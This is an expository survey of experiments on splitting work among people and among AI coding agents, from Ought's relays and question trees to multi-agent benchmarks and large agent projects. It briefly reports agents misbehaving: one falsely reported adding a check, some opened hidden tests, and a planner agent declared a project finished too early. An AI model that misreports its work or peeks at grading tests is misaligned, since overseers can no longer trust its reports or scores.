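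The 41 players in the longest chain had almost seven hours between them to count the numbers below 10<sup>40</sup> that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighboring digits that always differ by one. Their program kept track of which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes to understand the puzzle, read the code and find a mistake that nobody knew about.

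A small test might have exposed the bug. The only ten-digit number that qualifies is 9876543210, and a program that ignores the first digit would miss the 9. Three strategies seemed to help in the relay: writing tests for parts of a problem, keeping a list of good next tasks, and spending part of a turn tidying the notes for the next player.

One player later recalled that some puzzles came with ten pages of notes on everything people had tried and no clear next step. Reading them could take the player's full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had already identified a step that could be understood by itself. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the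 puzzle and the program.

Ought treated the relay as exploratory. The solo times were estimates, and there was no control group. Most players had only a few turns, and they usually needed several to learn to make the next player's work easier instead of trying to get as far as possible. Ought could not tell how much of the failure was due to the choice of puzzles, the players' skill, the software or the relay itself.

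A relay also differs from a question tree. Relay players could see the whole puzzle and all the earlier work, while a worker in a tree sees only one question. But relay players could not hand a subproblem to someone else and use the answer in the same turn.

### A relay that worked

People can build on each other's work even when each has only a short turn. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives in each. After each game, they edited the message they had received from the previous player and passed it on. The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more on average. In most games, the chains got as far as people who played alone with unlimited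 lives, and used about as many lives.

The games had simple rules, and the typical message grew from only two sentences to six over the eight generations. Players could test the advice immediately by playing. If one player did badly, the useful parts of the message often survived, and the next player could still do well. Each player's bonus depended partly on how the next player performed, so players had a reason to write clearly.

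These chains show that strangers can accumulate knowledge through short written notes, which the strong form of the Factored Cognition Hypothesis requires for tasks that people normally learn over a long time. However, the players didn't divide the games into parts. Everyone played from the first level and could see for themselves what the note had left out. The method may also work less well for AI agents. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) adapted the design for six AI models, and all six learned less in a chain than alone, mainly because the agents wrote each note from the previous note instead of the full record.

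### Question trees with human workers

Ought also tested question trees, using software called Mosaic that showed each participant one question at a time. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or split it into smaller ones.

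A reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took groups at least one to two hours when they worked on it in isolated pieces, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." The 90-second limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write.

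In 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers through trees of subtasks and asked them to judge answers instead. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting up any interesting task had required "extremely large trees of work." It also made little sense to rebuild an expert's answer from small pieces if the expert could supply it and someone could check it.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters, about a hundred words. Two experts who had read the entire review proposed different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to trick the judge. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each one, a new judge decided which expert's reply to believe, and could ask more questions if necessary.

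By the time of its 2019 report, Ought had not shown that people could reliably solve problems in isolated pieces. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on a tree of 42 subquestions in 195 assignments, and the tree was still unfinished after more than two months. To get the trees finished, Ought had the experts choose a single path through the tree and settle the dispute there, which made the game more like debate.

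### Programming in microtasks

Microtask programming divides a program into jobs so small that a newcomer can do one in a few minutes. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* reports the first direct comparison with ordinary programming. Aghayi and LaToza asked 28 developers to build part of an online shop, randomly assigning 14 to work alone and 14 to work in two crowds of seven. Everyone had 205 minutes to program.

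The developers who worked alone had an existing project of about 2,000 lines and a list of nine tasks. Crowd members saw only one function at a time and a description of what it should do. In one kind of microtask, they had 15 minutes to choose something the function couldn't do yet, write a test for it and then write the code. In the other kind, they reviewed someone else's code and accepted or rejected it. Aghayi and LaToza measured each session's output with hidden tests for 39 behaviors the finished program should have.

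| Average result | Developers working alone | Crowds of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until a developer's first line of code | 52 | 39 |
| Minutes until a developer's first finished task | 164 | 44 |
| Working behaviors per session, out of 39 | 5.28 | 29.5 |
| Working behaviors per developer per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Code quality on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Aghayi and LaToza report that a crowd worked 5.76 times as fast as one developer, though the averages in the table give 5.6. Each crowd had seven people, so each person was less productive than a developer working alone, by a factor of about 1.3. Four experienced developers rated the code's quality without knowing who had written it, and the difference between their ratings of the crowds' code and the individual developers' code was not statistically significant.

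The time to a first contribution fell from 164 to 44 minutes partly because the tasks were smaller. A developer's first microtask contained seven lines of code on average, while the first ordinary task contained 51. The crowd members also had software ready to use, whereas developers working alone had to download the project and set it up. Those developers needed most of the session to finish one task, so the crowds' lead might have shrunk over a longer project. The estimates of speed and quality are also uncertain because there were only two crowds.

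The crowd members were less isolated than workers in a question tree, because they could ask and answer questions, follow a news feed about the project and see comments on their work. They spent about 40 percent of their time on activities other than microtasks, including breaks and this communication. They also reworked a lot of code. Reviewers rejected 46 of 94 contributions in one session and 43 of 130 in the other, and only 54 percent of the code developers submitted remained at the end. The crowds thus had coordination overhead, but it was small enough that adding people still greatly increased output.

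None of these figures include the work of designing the program. Before the sessions, the researchers had decided which functions the shop needed and described each one in detail, including how it should handle particular errors. They also gave the crowds each function's signature, which specifies its name, inputs and outputs. The developers working alone had the same descriptions and an example to copy, so the experiment compared two ways of implementing a largely finished design.

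Aghayi and LaToza did not measure how long these preparations took, but they describe an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer spent two weeks analyzing the requirements and preparing the design. Six workers then used microtasks to build a web application in four weeks, so the preparation took a third of the project's six weeks. The team would have needed to do some of that work even without microtasks.

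### Finding a split and working within one

Relay players had ten minutes per turn and crowd members had at most 15 minutes per microtask, so turn length can't explain why their results were so different. A more likely explanation is that relay players had to work out for themselves which smaller problems, once solved, would solve the puzzle, while crowd members worked within a split that the researchers had already made.

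Working out how to split a problem usually requires understanding the whole problem, which is hard to do in ten minutes. Working on one part may require much less understanding. In the relay, one player had to realize that the puzzle needed a fast test for prime numbers before a later player could write it. Writing the test was then about as self-contained as a microtask.

The two experiments differed in other ways. The relay puzzles needed mathematical insight, while the online shop mostly needed routine code. Crowd members worked at the same time, were paid, and had to test and review their work. A better comparison would give two groups the same puzzles and only one group a plan.

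Ought's tree experiments also suggest that finding good ways to split a problem is difficult. Ought had expected players of the judging game to discover good ways of questioning the experts by trying to win. Some interesting tactics emerged, but many suited only music reviews or the rules of that game. Ought concluded that developing good strategies required intensive work by a few people, preferably with a background in logic and probability. It decided to have its own staff design the strategies and then test whether participants could carry them out.

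But a split that someone supplies in advance may be wrong. Planning ahead is still appealing, as an earlier system from Stanford and the University of Rochester shows. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organized paid experts from the internet into a sequence of linked tasks, with software to manage the handoffs. They intended the system for complicated goals such as engineering and design, in which the parts depend on each other.

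Three members of that group, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, later followed 22 workers in six teams that each had to develop a web product according to a fixed workflow (*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, 2018). The workflows helped people coordinate, but often prevented them from changing the plan when they learned something new. The researchers argue that any sufficiently complex goal requires such changes, so no fixed workflow can be enough, however carefully designed. Six case studies can't prove something that general, but the claim is consistent with Conway's point that people have to divide the work before they understand the problem well.

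A related project tried to fix this with software that let three crowds of hired experts reorganize themselves as they worked, for example by creating a new team when something unexpected came up. Reorganizing gives up some of the isolation that factored problem solving depends on, because somebody must know enough about the whole project to see that the plan needs to change.

In the online shop, the fixed plan worked partly because the researchers already knew what the program should do, so they could write function descriptions that were unlikely to change within four hours. The relay's puzzles also had fixed goals, but the players had to explore several approaches before they could know which smaller problems mattered. For that kind of problem, working out how to divide it is a large part of solving it.

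### Judging one step of an argument

Even when a problem is divided well, the workers may lack the information they need. Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert from Ought read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

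Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as a smaller claim and the quotations about it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The judges did not have to break the argument into steps themselves. At least four judges rated each step, and the main claim passed only if every step did.

Ought analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only a main claim did no better than chance. With the most favorable settings for combining the judges' ratings, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 other true claims. It was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for calling every claim false.

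Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and another plausible choice reduced the accuracy to 59 percent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. There was no clear evidence that arguments with smaller claims worked better than those that went straight from quotations to the main claim. The experts had also chosen claims that suited this kind of argument, so the method might do worse on other claims.

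Some errors occurred because the important information was spread throughout a review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats," which seemed to fit. The review made clear in several places that they were young adults, and mentioned that one was a college graduate. But the second expert could show the judges only about 200 characters, and no passage of that length proved the claim false.

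In other cases the evidence was missing. One reviewer was pleased about a film's artistic treatment of history and glad that it was reaching audiences despite a ban in China. The false claim was that the reviewer was glad to see the film's *political statement* spread. The smaller claims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement but did not connect them, and judges overlooked the gap. The second expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that a connection was missing. Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims as well, but had not yet tested this.

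## Do small teams of AI coding agents fail in the same ways?

Ought's relay had no control group, so nobody knows how many of its puzzles the same programmers would have solved alone. AI agents make that comparison much easier. Researchers can give one copy of a model a whole programming task, divide the same task among several other copies, and grade both results with the same tests. The *coordination gap* is the single agent's success rate minus the team's. The copies are equally skilled and the tests don't depend on anyone's opinion, so the gap mostly reflects how the researchers divided the work and what they let the agents know.

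### Two requests for the same code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap with ParallACT, a set of 155 tasks. Each task starts with a real open-source program and two requests for changes, of the kind two developers might separately give their own agents. In the 70 *complementary* tasks, one change relies on the other, so the agents have to agree on an interface. In the 85 *contradictory* tasks, both changes affect the same code and their obvious implementations conflict, although a single program can satisfy both requests.

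One contradictory task concerns Ansible, a program for managing computers. Ansible has a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name. One request was to make the function reject names with accented letters, such as "křížek." The other was to add an option to accept names joined by dots, such as "foo.bar." Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each took one request. One rewrote the inside of the function, while the other added the option to the old version. Each agent's code passed the tests for its own request, but no automatic merge of the two versions passed both sets. A single agent given both requests solved the task.

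Mediratta and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks (50 contradictory and 35 complementary). They ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on all 155, using two programs for running agents. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests, with the open-weight results averaged.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
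|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| One agent that must delegate both requests | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
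| Two agents at once, with messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

When two copies of Opus 4.8 worked at the same time without knowing about each other, success fell from 62 to 16 percent on contradictory tasks and from 86 to 57 percent on complementary ones. Telling Opus 4.8 that another agent existed made no statistically significant difference. Messages helped a little. With the best of four messaging arrangements, success reached 32 percent on contradictory tasks and 77 percent on complementary ones. On contradictory tasks, that arrangement used more than twice as much computation as a single agent.

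Taking turns worked much better than working simultaneously and used about as much computation. The second agent could build on the first one's finished code. Giving each agent a second turn increased computation by a third to a half or more without clearly improving the results. Taking turns also gives up the time that parallel work is supposed to save, and with hundreds of agents, most would spend nearly all their time waiting.

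The second agent sometimes did worse when it could also see the history of the first one's edits. Agents with the history overwrote most of their predecessor's latest work in 30 percent of handoffs, compared with 15 percent without it. They often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own request. The developers Grinter studied also consulted old versions, but they knew that a colleague might have had a different purpose.

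### One agent that sees both requests but must delegate them

The delegating agent, which Mediratta and colleagues call the orchestrator, resembles an asker in a question tree. It received both requests but could not edit any code. It had to give each request to a separate subagent, decide what else to tell them, and make sure the program ended up with both changes.

With Opus 4.8, the orchestrator succeeded on 29 of the 50 contradictory tasks and 27 of the 35 complementary tasks, while an agent that did the work itself succeeded on 31 and 30. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The open-weight models lost 13 to 14 points by delegating, a statistically significant loss across all of them together. Working alone, they did about as well as Opus 4.8 on the 85 tasks that every model attempted, so weaker programming doesn't fully explain the loss. Delegation therefore does some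 harm, and 85 tasks are too few to show that Opus 4.8 avoids it.

On contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 still lost only 4 points through delegation, compared with 46 points when two unaware agents worked in parallel and neither had both requests. This suggests that most of the larger loss came from a lack of global context, not from having two agents write the code. The orchestrator could warn each subagent about the other's request, or run the second only after the first had finished. The subagents could also read the entire program, which makes their job easier than that of a worker who sees only a question.

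### Why messages helped so little

In 88 percent of conversations about contradictory tasks, the two copies of Opus 4.8 discussed the code that both had to change, and in 59 percent they reached a specific agreement. But agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only about a fifth before their first edit.

On contradictory tasks, 61 percent of the runs in which the agents reached an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, meaning that both agents had changed the same lines and the version-control software couldn't tell which change to keep. Some pairs implemented the same design but used different variable names or quotation marks. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to the other.

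When each agent also received its partner's request, success on contradictory tasks rose to 56 percent. In 85 percent of these conversations, the agents decided who would own the disputed code. When they did, they succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent when they didn't. However, the instructions also explained that the two sets of changes would be merged and that both requests had to work afterward, which agents in the ordinary messaging arrangements weren't told. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing the goal, so the experiment can't show how much came from knowing the other request.

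An earlier study with older models found a similar gap. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add one feature to the same program. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and sorted their causes into three types:

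- **Expectation (42 percent):** An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out. In one case, both agents announced where they would add their code, and one then ignored the other's addition.
- **Commitment (32 percent):** An agent failed to do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program.
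- **Communication (26 percent):** The agents never exchanged the information they needed. One asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no answer.

These agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, which reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly increase success for any of them. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do, so their changes could merge cleanly and still not work together.

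In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 30 percent with four. Success should fall somewhat if each additional agent adds another feature that has to work. But if two independent pairs each succeeded 68.6 percent of the time, both would succeed 47 percent of the time, which is still higher than the 30 percent observed with four agents.

Khatua and colleagues describe many of their agents' messages as vague or inaccurate, whereas Opus 4.8's messages in ParallACT were mostly relevant. Newer models may be better at choosing what to say, although the tasks also differed. In both studies, agents still failed to act on messages they had received.

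### How much can a better specification do?

If messages arrive too late, another remedy is to write a more detailed specification before the work starts. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested this on 51 small programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. Each task was to write a Python class, which is a set of functions that share data. Either one agent wrote all the functions, or two agents each wrote every other function and a program pasted their work together. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed as the specification became less detailed.

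| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
| Only the functions' names, inputs and outputs | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 |

In one task, the full description of a function said to add a job to "the job_listings list," so both agents knew how the class stored its jobs. The simplified description said only to "Publish positions," so they had to guess, and might guess differently.

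A better specification raised the pair's score by 34 points and the single agent's by 33, so the gap between them barely changed. Repeating the experiment three times with the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 gave gaps of 26 to 39 points.

Chacón Sartori had deliberately made disagreements likely by telling one agent always to use lists, which store items in order, and the other always to use dictionaries, which store each item under a label. Unlike the single agent, the pair also couldn't see the constructor, the code that sets up the class's shared data.

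A follow-up separated some of these effects. The gap was 19.8 points when no agent could see the constructor and averaged 15.7 when every agent could, so hidden information explains only part of the original result. Chacón Sartori concludes that the rest doesn't depend on the artificial preferences, but both agents in every pair still had them, so the follow-up can't show how large the gap would be for agents without opposing instructions.

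Parnas would also have advised against this division, because assigning alternate functions to different agents split the decision about how to store the data between them. Giving each agent whole classes would have left fewer choices to coordinate.

Chacón Sartori also tested whether a third agent could fix the failures by merging the two agents' code. The original two had worked only from the functions' names, inputs and outputs. When the third agent had the same specification, the merged code passed 52.7 percent of the tests, and adding a report of the conflicts between the two agents' code didn't change the score. With the full specification instead, the score rose to 88.9 percent, almost the same as when one agent did the whole task. Adding the conflict report to the full specification lowered it to 82.3 percent.

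The conflict report could show the merging agent that one half of the class used a list and the other a dictionary, but the agent needed the full specification to tell which was right. With the full specification, it could also have ignored both halves and rewritten the class, since one agent working from scratch did equally well. The experiment shows that the full specification was enough for a good result, but not whether the first two agents' work contributed to it.

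### Team size, coordinators and a rounding error

Larger teams may coordinate differently from pairs, and studies of pairs provide little evidence about how message volume grows with team size. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and most file operations in 1,902 runs with teams of up to sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, each agent held part of the specification for a single function. In others, the agents wrote successive steps of a calculation.

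In teams of up to eight agents, the number of messages grew roughly as Brooks's formula for pairs would suggest. Teams that divided one specification among their agents sent an average of 6 messages with two agents, 29 with four and 71 with eight. Much of this growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time. But the specification had only four parts, so the eight-agent teams had more agents than the task could use. The four agents without a part sent 62 percent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

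A sixteen-step calculation gave every agent in the largest team something to do. Teams sent 21 messages on average with four agents, 47 with eight and 47 with sixteen. The number stopped rising because agents in the largest teams mostly addressed everyone at once. But if agents read everything addressed to them, doubling the team from eight to sixteen more than quadrupled the total reading. The eight-agent teams sent about 35 messages to individuals and 12 to the whole team, which makes about 120 messages to read. The sixteen-agent teams sent about 12 to individuals and 34 to the whole team, which makes about 520.

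Destefanis and Aste also tried naming one agent as coordinator. Doing so did not concentrate messages around that agent or reliably improve success, even when two agents had contradictory rules and needed someone to settle the conflict. Agents in the main runs had sometimes opened the hidden tests, so Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important conditions in 244 sealed runs. The coordinator again made no difference to success.

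Only the coordinator's own instructions mentioned its title, and it knew no more about the task than its teammates. Brooks's surgeon, by contrast, designed the whole program, and the orchestrator in ParallACT had both requests. The result therefore shows that the title alone did not help, which is weak evidence against leadership in general.

The most striking failure involved an eight-step program for calculating invoices. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten, each time over when to round amounts of money. The agent calculating the tax in step seven had instructions to pass the result on unrounded, and the agent preparing the invoice in step eight had instructions to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent had both instructions.

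To see how this can go wrong, suppose an item costs $15.43, the customer gets 20 percent off, and the tax is 10 percent.

| | Round once at the end | Round the tax first |
|---|---|---|
| Price after discount | $12.344 | $12.344 |
| Tax | $1.2344 | $1.23 |
| Sum | $13.5784 | $13.574 |
| Total on the invoice | **$13.58** | **$13.57** |

The tests required an exact match, so a one-cent difference caused a failure. Neither method is obviously wrong. Rounding once at the end even makes the invoice look wrong, because it lists a price of $12.34 and tax of $1.23 but a total of $13.58. An agent that notices this might reasonably think the rounding should have happened earlier.

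The teams discussed rounding in all ten failed runs and sent more messages than the four-agent teams. Destefanis and Aste conclude that no agent was responsible for the interface between the two steps. This is consistent with Conway's law, since the problem appeared only when the boundary between steps became a boundary between agents.

But giving each agent a single step doesn't always cause failure. In the sixteen-step calculation, teams of sixteen also had one step per agent, and they succeeded in all 20 runs where they could choose how to use files. The invoice program was difficult because two instructions that made sense only together went to different agents. The ten failures are also less independent than failures by ten different human teams would be, because copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to repeat the same mistake. Showing both agents one worked example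 of a finished invoice might have prevented all ten failures.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Human developers reduce these problems by working on separate copies of a program, merging their changes often and running tests after each merge. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) gave agents a similar routine. A manager agent works out which parts of a program depend on each other and assigns closely connected parts to the same agent. Each agent edits its own copy and tests its changes before submitting them. If the changes conflict with the main version, the agent that submitted them has to resolve the conflict.

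With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team scored 63.3 percent on reproducing research papers and 59.1 percent on writing Python libraries, while a single agent scored 57.2 and 53.1 percent. Using a team helped the weaker MiniMax 2.5 much more, raising its score from 10.5 to 36.1 percent on papers and from 42.3 to 57.0 percent on libraries. Doubling the single agents' step limit did not produce similar gains.

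When agents using Claude shared one workspace instead of having separate copies, with only instructions not to interfere with each other, they scored 55.5 percent on the research papers, slightly worse than one agent. Even with separate copies, teams took longer than a single agent for every model and both kinds of task, and teams using Claude cost two to four times as much. On the libraries, eight agents did worse than four.

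The manager could also misjudge what to delegate. In one run on a library called minitorch, it assigned several files but never the one that many of the tests depended on, and the team passed 8.7 percent of the tests. In another run it assigned that file, and the team passed 34.3 percent. One agent working alone passed 17.4 percent, so the team did worse than a single agent under the first plan and better under the second.

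Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, tried to make agents keep their commitments. Their agents cannot send each other ordinary messages. An agent instead records what its part of the program will provide, such as the names of functions and the information they need. The software that runs the agents then does three things with this record:

- It creates placeholders, so that other agents can start writing code that uses the unfinished part.
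- It compares the finished code with the record and rejects the code if they visibly disagree.
- If an agent changes the record, it stops the agents that rely on it from finishing until they have read the new version.

The software also stores useful discoveries and shows them to an agent when it opens the relevant code. With messages, the agent has to remember to look for them.

Across five models and three sets of tasks, teams using this method scored 28.2 percent higher than teams that exchanged ordinary messages. They also scored 10.6 percent higher than single agents, averaging 0.521 against 0.471 on a scale where 1 means passing every test, but produced 46 percent more text. With Opus 4.8, the advantage over single agents almost disappeared. On two sets of tasks, teams using the method scored 0.70 and 0.68, single agents scored 0.71 and 0.65, and teams with ordinary messages scored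 0.52 and 0.51. For that model, the method mainly removed the harm caused by dividing the work.

Dividing the work helped more on harder tasks. In a single set of runs with Opus 4.6, an agent working alone did best on the easy tasks and slightly better than any team on the medium ones, but the team with recorded commitments did best on the hard ones. When the lead agent could choose the team size for each task, it used just one agent for 39 of 104. This saved time without lowering the average score.

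The automatic comparison can catch a missing function or the wrong number of inputs, but it doesn't run the code. It would accept a function that returns a tax of either $1.2344 or $1.23, because both are numbers. Agents would still need to test the finished invoice to find the rounding error.

### Which failures recur, and which come from the experiments?

Mismatched assumptions clearly recur in small teams of agents. The rounding rule was split between the agents much as the relevant facts were split between the designers of Ariane 4 and the engineers of Ariane 5, except that the agents could talk to each other and did. In 53 percent of the complementary tasks that Opus 4.8 failed, the changes merged without conflict but used different names, inputs or forms of data. Human programmers make the same kinds of errors at interfaces.

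Coordination overhead also recurs in teams of agents. Xue and colleagues analyzed teams that used ordinary messages and found that 27 percent of the computation went to repeated exploration of the same material and another 22 percent to rework caused by incompatible decisions. Developers at Lucent were delayed waiting for answers, but agents often carried on without reading the answer, so poor communication led to incompatible code where it might have led people to wait.

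The design of the experiment partly explains the size of the gap in ParallACT. Mediratta and colleagues selected tasks that needed coordination and discarded any contradictory task that simple merging could solve, so the 16 percent success rate doesn't predict how often two agents would interfere with each other on an ordinary project. The researchers also merged the agents' work only after both had finished. Version-control software and a very small AI model tried to combine the changes, and neither agent could see the result or repair it. The developers Grinter studied could fix what broke each time they assembled their program.

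This restriction probably matters a lot. Agents that took turns could see and adapt to each other's code, and they recovered most of the loss without exchanging messages. Testing the parts separately was no substitute for seeing the other agent's code. When Mediratta and colleagues let each parallel agent run the tests for its own request, both agents' code passed those tests in nearly every contradictory task, but the merged code passed in only 38 percent. A single agent that could run both sets of tests succeeded in 98 percent.

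All these experiments used tasks that one agent could attempt alone, because the researchers needed a single agent to compare the teams with. The results show what agents lose when researchers divide work that didn't need dividing, but they provide much less evidence about problems too large for any one agent.

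## When do large numbers of AI agents succeed on one problem?

The teams in those experiments had at most sixteen agents. In 2026, AI companies put hundreds or thousands of agents on much harder problems, and several of these efforts succeeded. These successes are the strongest evidence that the benefits of dividing work among agents can outweigh the coordination overhead. However, most of the details come from the companies themselves, and none of their accounts compares the team with a single agent given the same amount of computation, so it is unclear how much better the teams did than one agent would have.

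### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. AI agents had found the proof in about 88 hours.

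OpenAI divided the work mainly by approach. The official problem has four versions. Proving either of the first two would show that the motion always stays smooth, and proving either of the others would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave the two possibilities to separate groups of agents and encouraged the groups to try different methods. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

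People made some of the most important decisions. OpenAI had also given its agents several easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that succeeded. According to Quanta Magazine, the agents also relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed.

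OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the proof among themselves, but it shows that they spent little of their effort on messages. All the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent a total of 2.7 million messages and produced about 48,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message. A team of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs, so this was fewer than one message for every 18 pairs, although one message may have reached many agents.

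GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People can therefore know that the proof is valid without trusting the agents or following their 2.7 million messages. They still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they wanted, but a theorem is much shorter than its proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars." The programmer and blogger Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

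A proof checker can also help agents divide the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had written the first complete formal proof, which Anthropic published in September. A formal proof consists of many smaller results, and the statement of each result is an unusually complete interface. An agent can use a result without knowing how another agent proved it, and the checker rejects the proof if the results don't fit together. The agents also had a plan to start from, because mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s.

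### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's compiler project was smaller, but its published account gives more detail about what went wrong. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99 percent of the tests in most standard test suites.

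No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and submitted the result. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on tests and other feedback for the agents. At first this made the work easy to divide, because hundreds of separate tests were failing and each agent could pick a different one. The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That was a single large task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which made them no more useful than one agent.

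The solution was to bring in GCC, an established C compiler that already worked:

1. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the program could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again, which narrowed down the location of the bug.

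Agents could now fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately, and finding those pairs took a further search.

The method depended on having a correct compiler to compare with. It also helped less with properties of the compiler as a whole. Programs built with Claude's compiler run less efficiently than those built with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. One part of Linux's startup code had to fit within 32 kilobytes, but Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler hands that part to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix such problems, but new features and repairs often broke something that had worked before. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who thought the result resembled "a competent textbook implementation." This is impressive,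 but it also means that the agents were building a kind of program with a design that experts already understood well.

### Hundreds of agents and a web browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave its agents a less clearly defined project. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Lin says Cursor's experiments used trillions of tokens but doesn't give a price.

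Cursor's first arrangement was similar to the one that worked for the compiler. Agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock so that only one agent could change it at a time. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

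Separating planning from coding helped, but it took several attempts to get right. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when one agent planned everything in advance, the team had to wait for its slowest worker and couldn't easily change course. An agent that planned, assigned tasks, and reviewed and merged code became overloaded and sometimes declared the project finished too early.

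The final design was a tree. A planner at the top was responsible for the whole project and wrote no code. It could give part of the project to another planner, which could divide that part further. Each worker at the bottom completed one task without information about the larger system or contact with other workers, then reported to the planner that had assigned the task.

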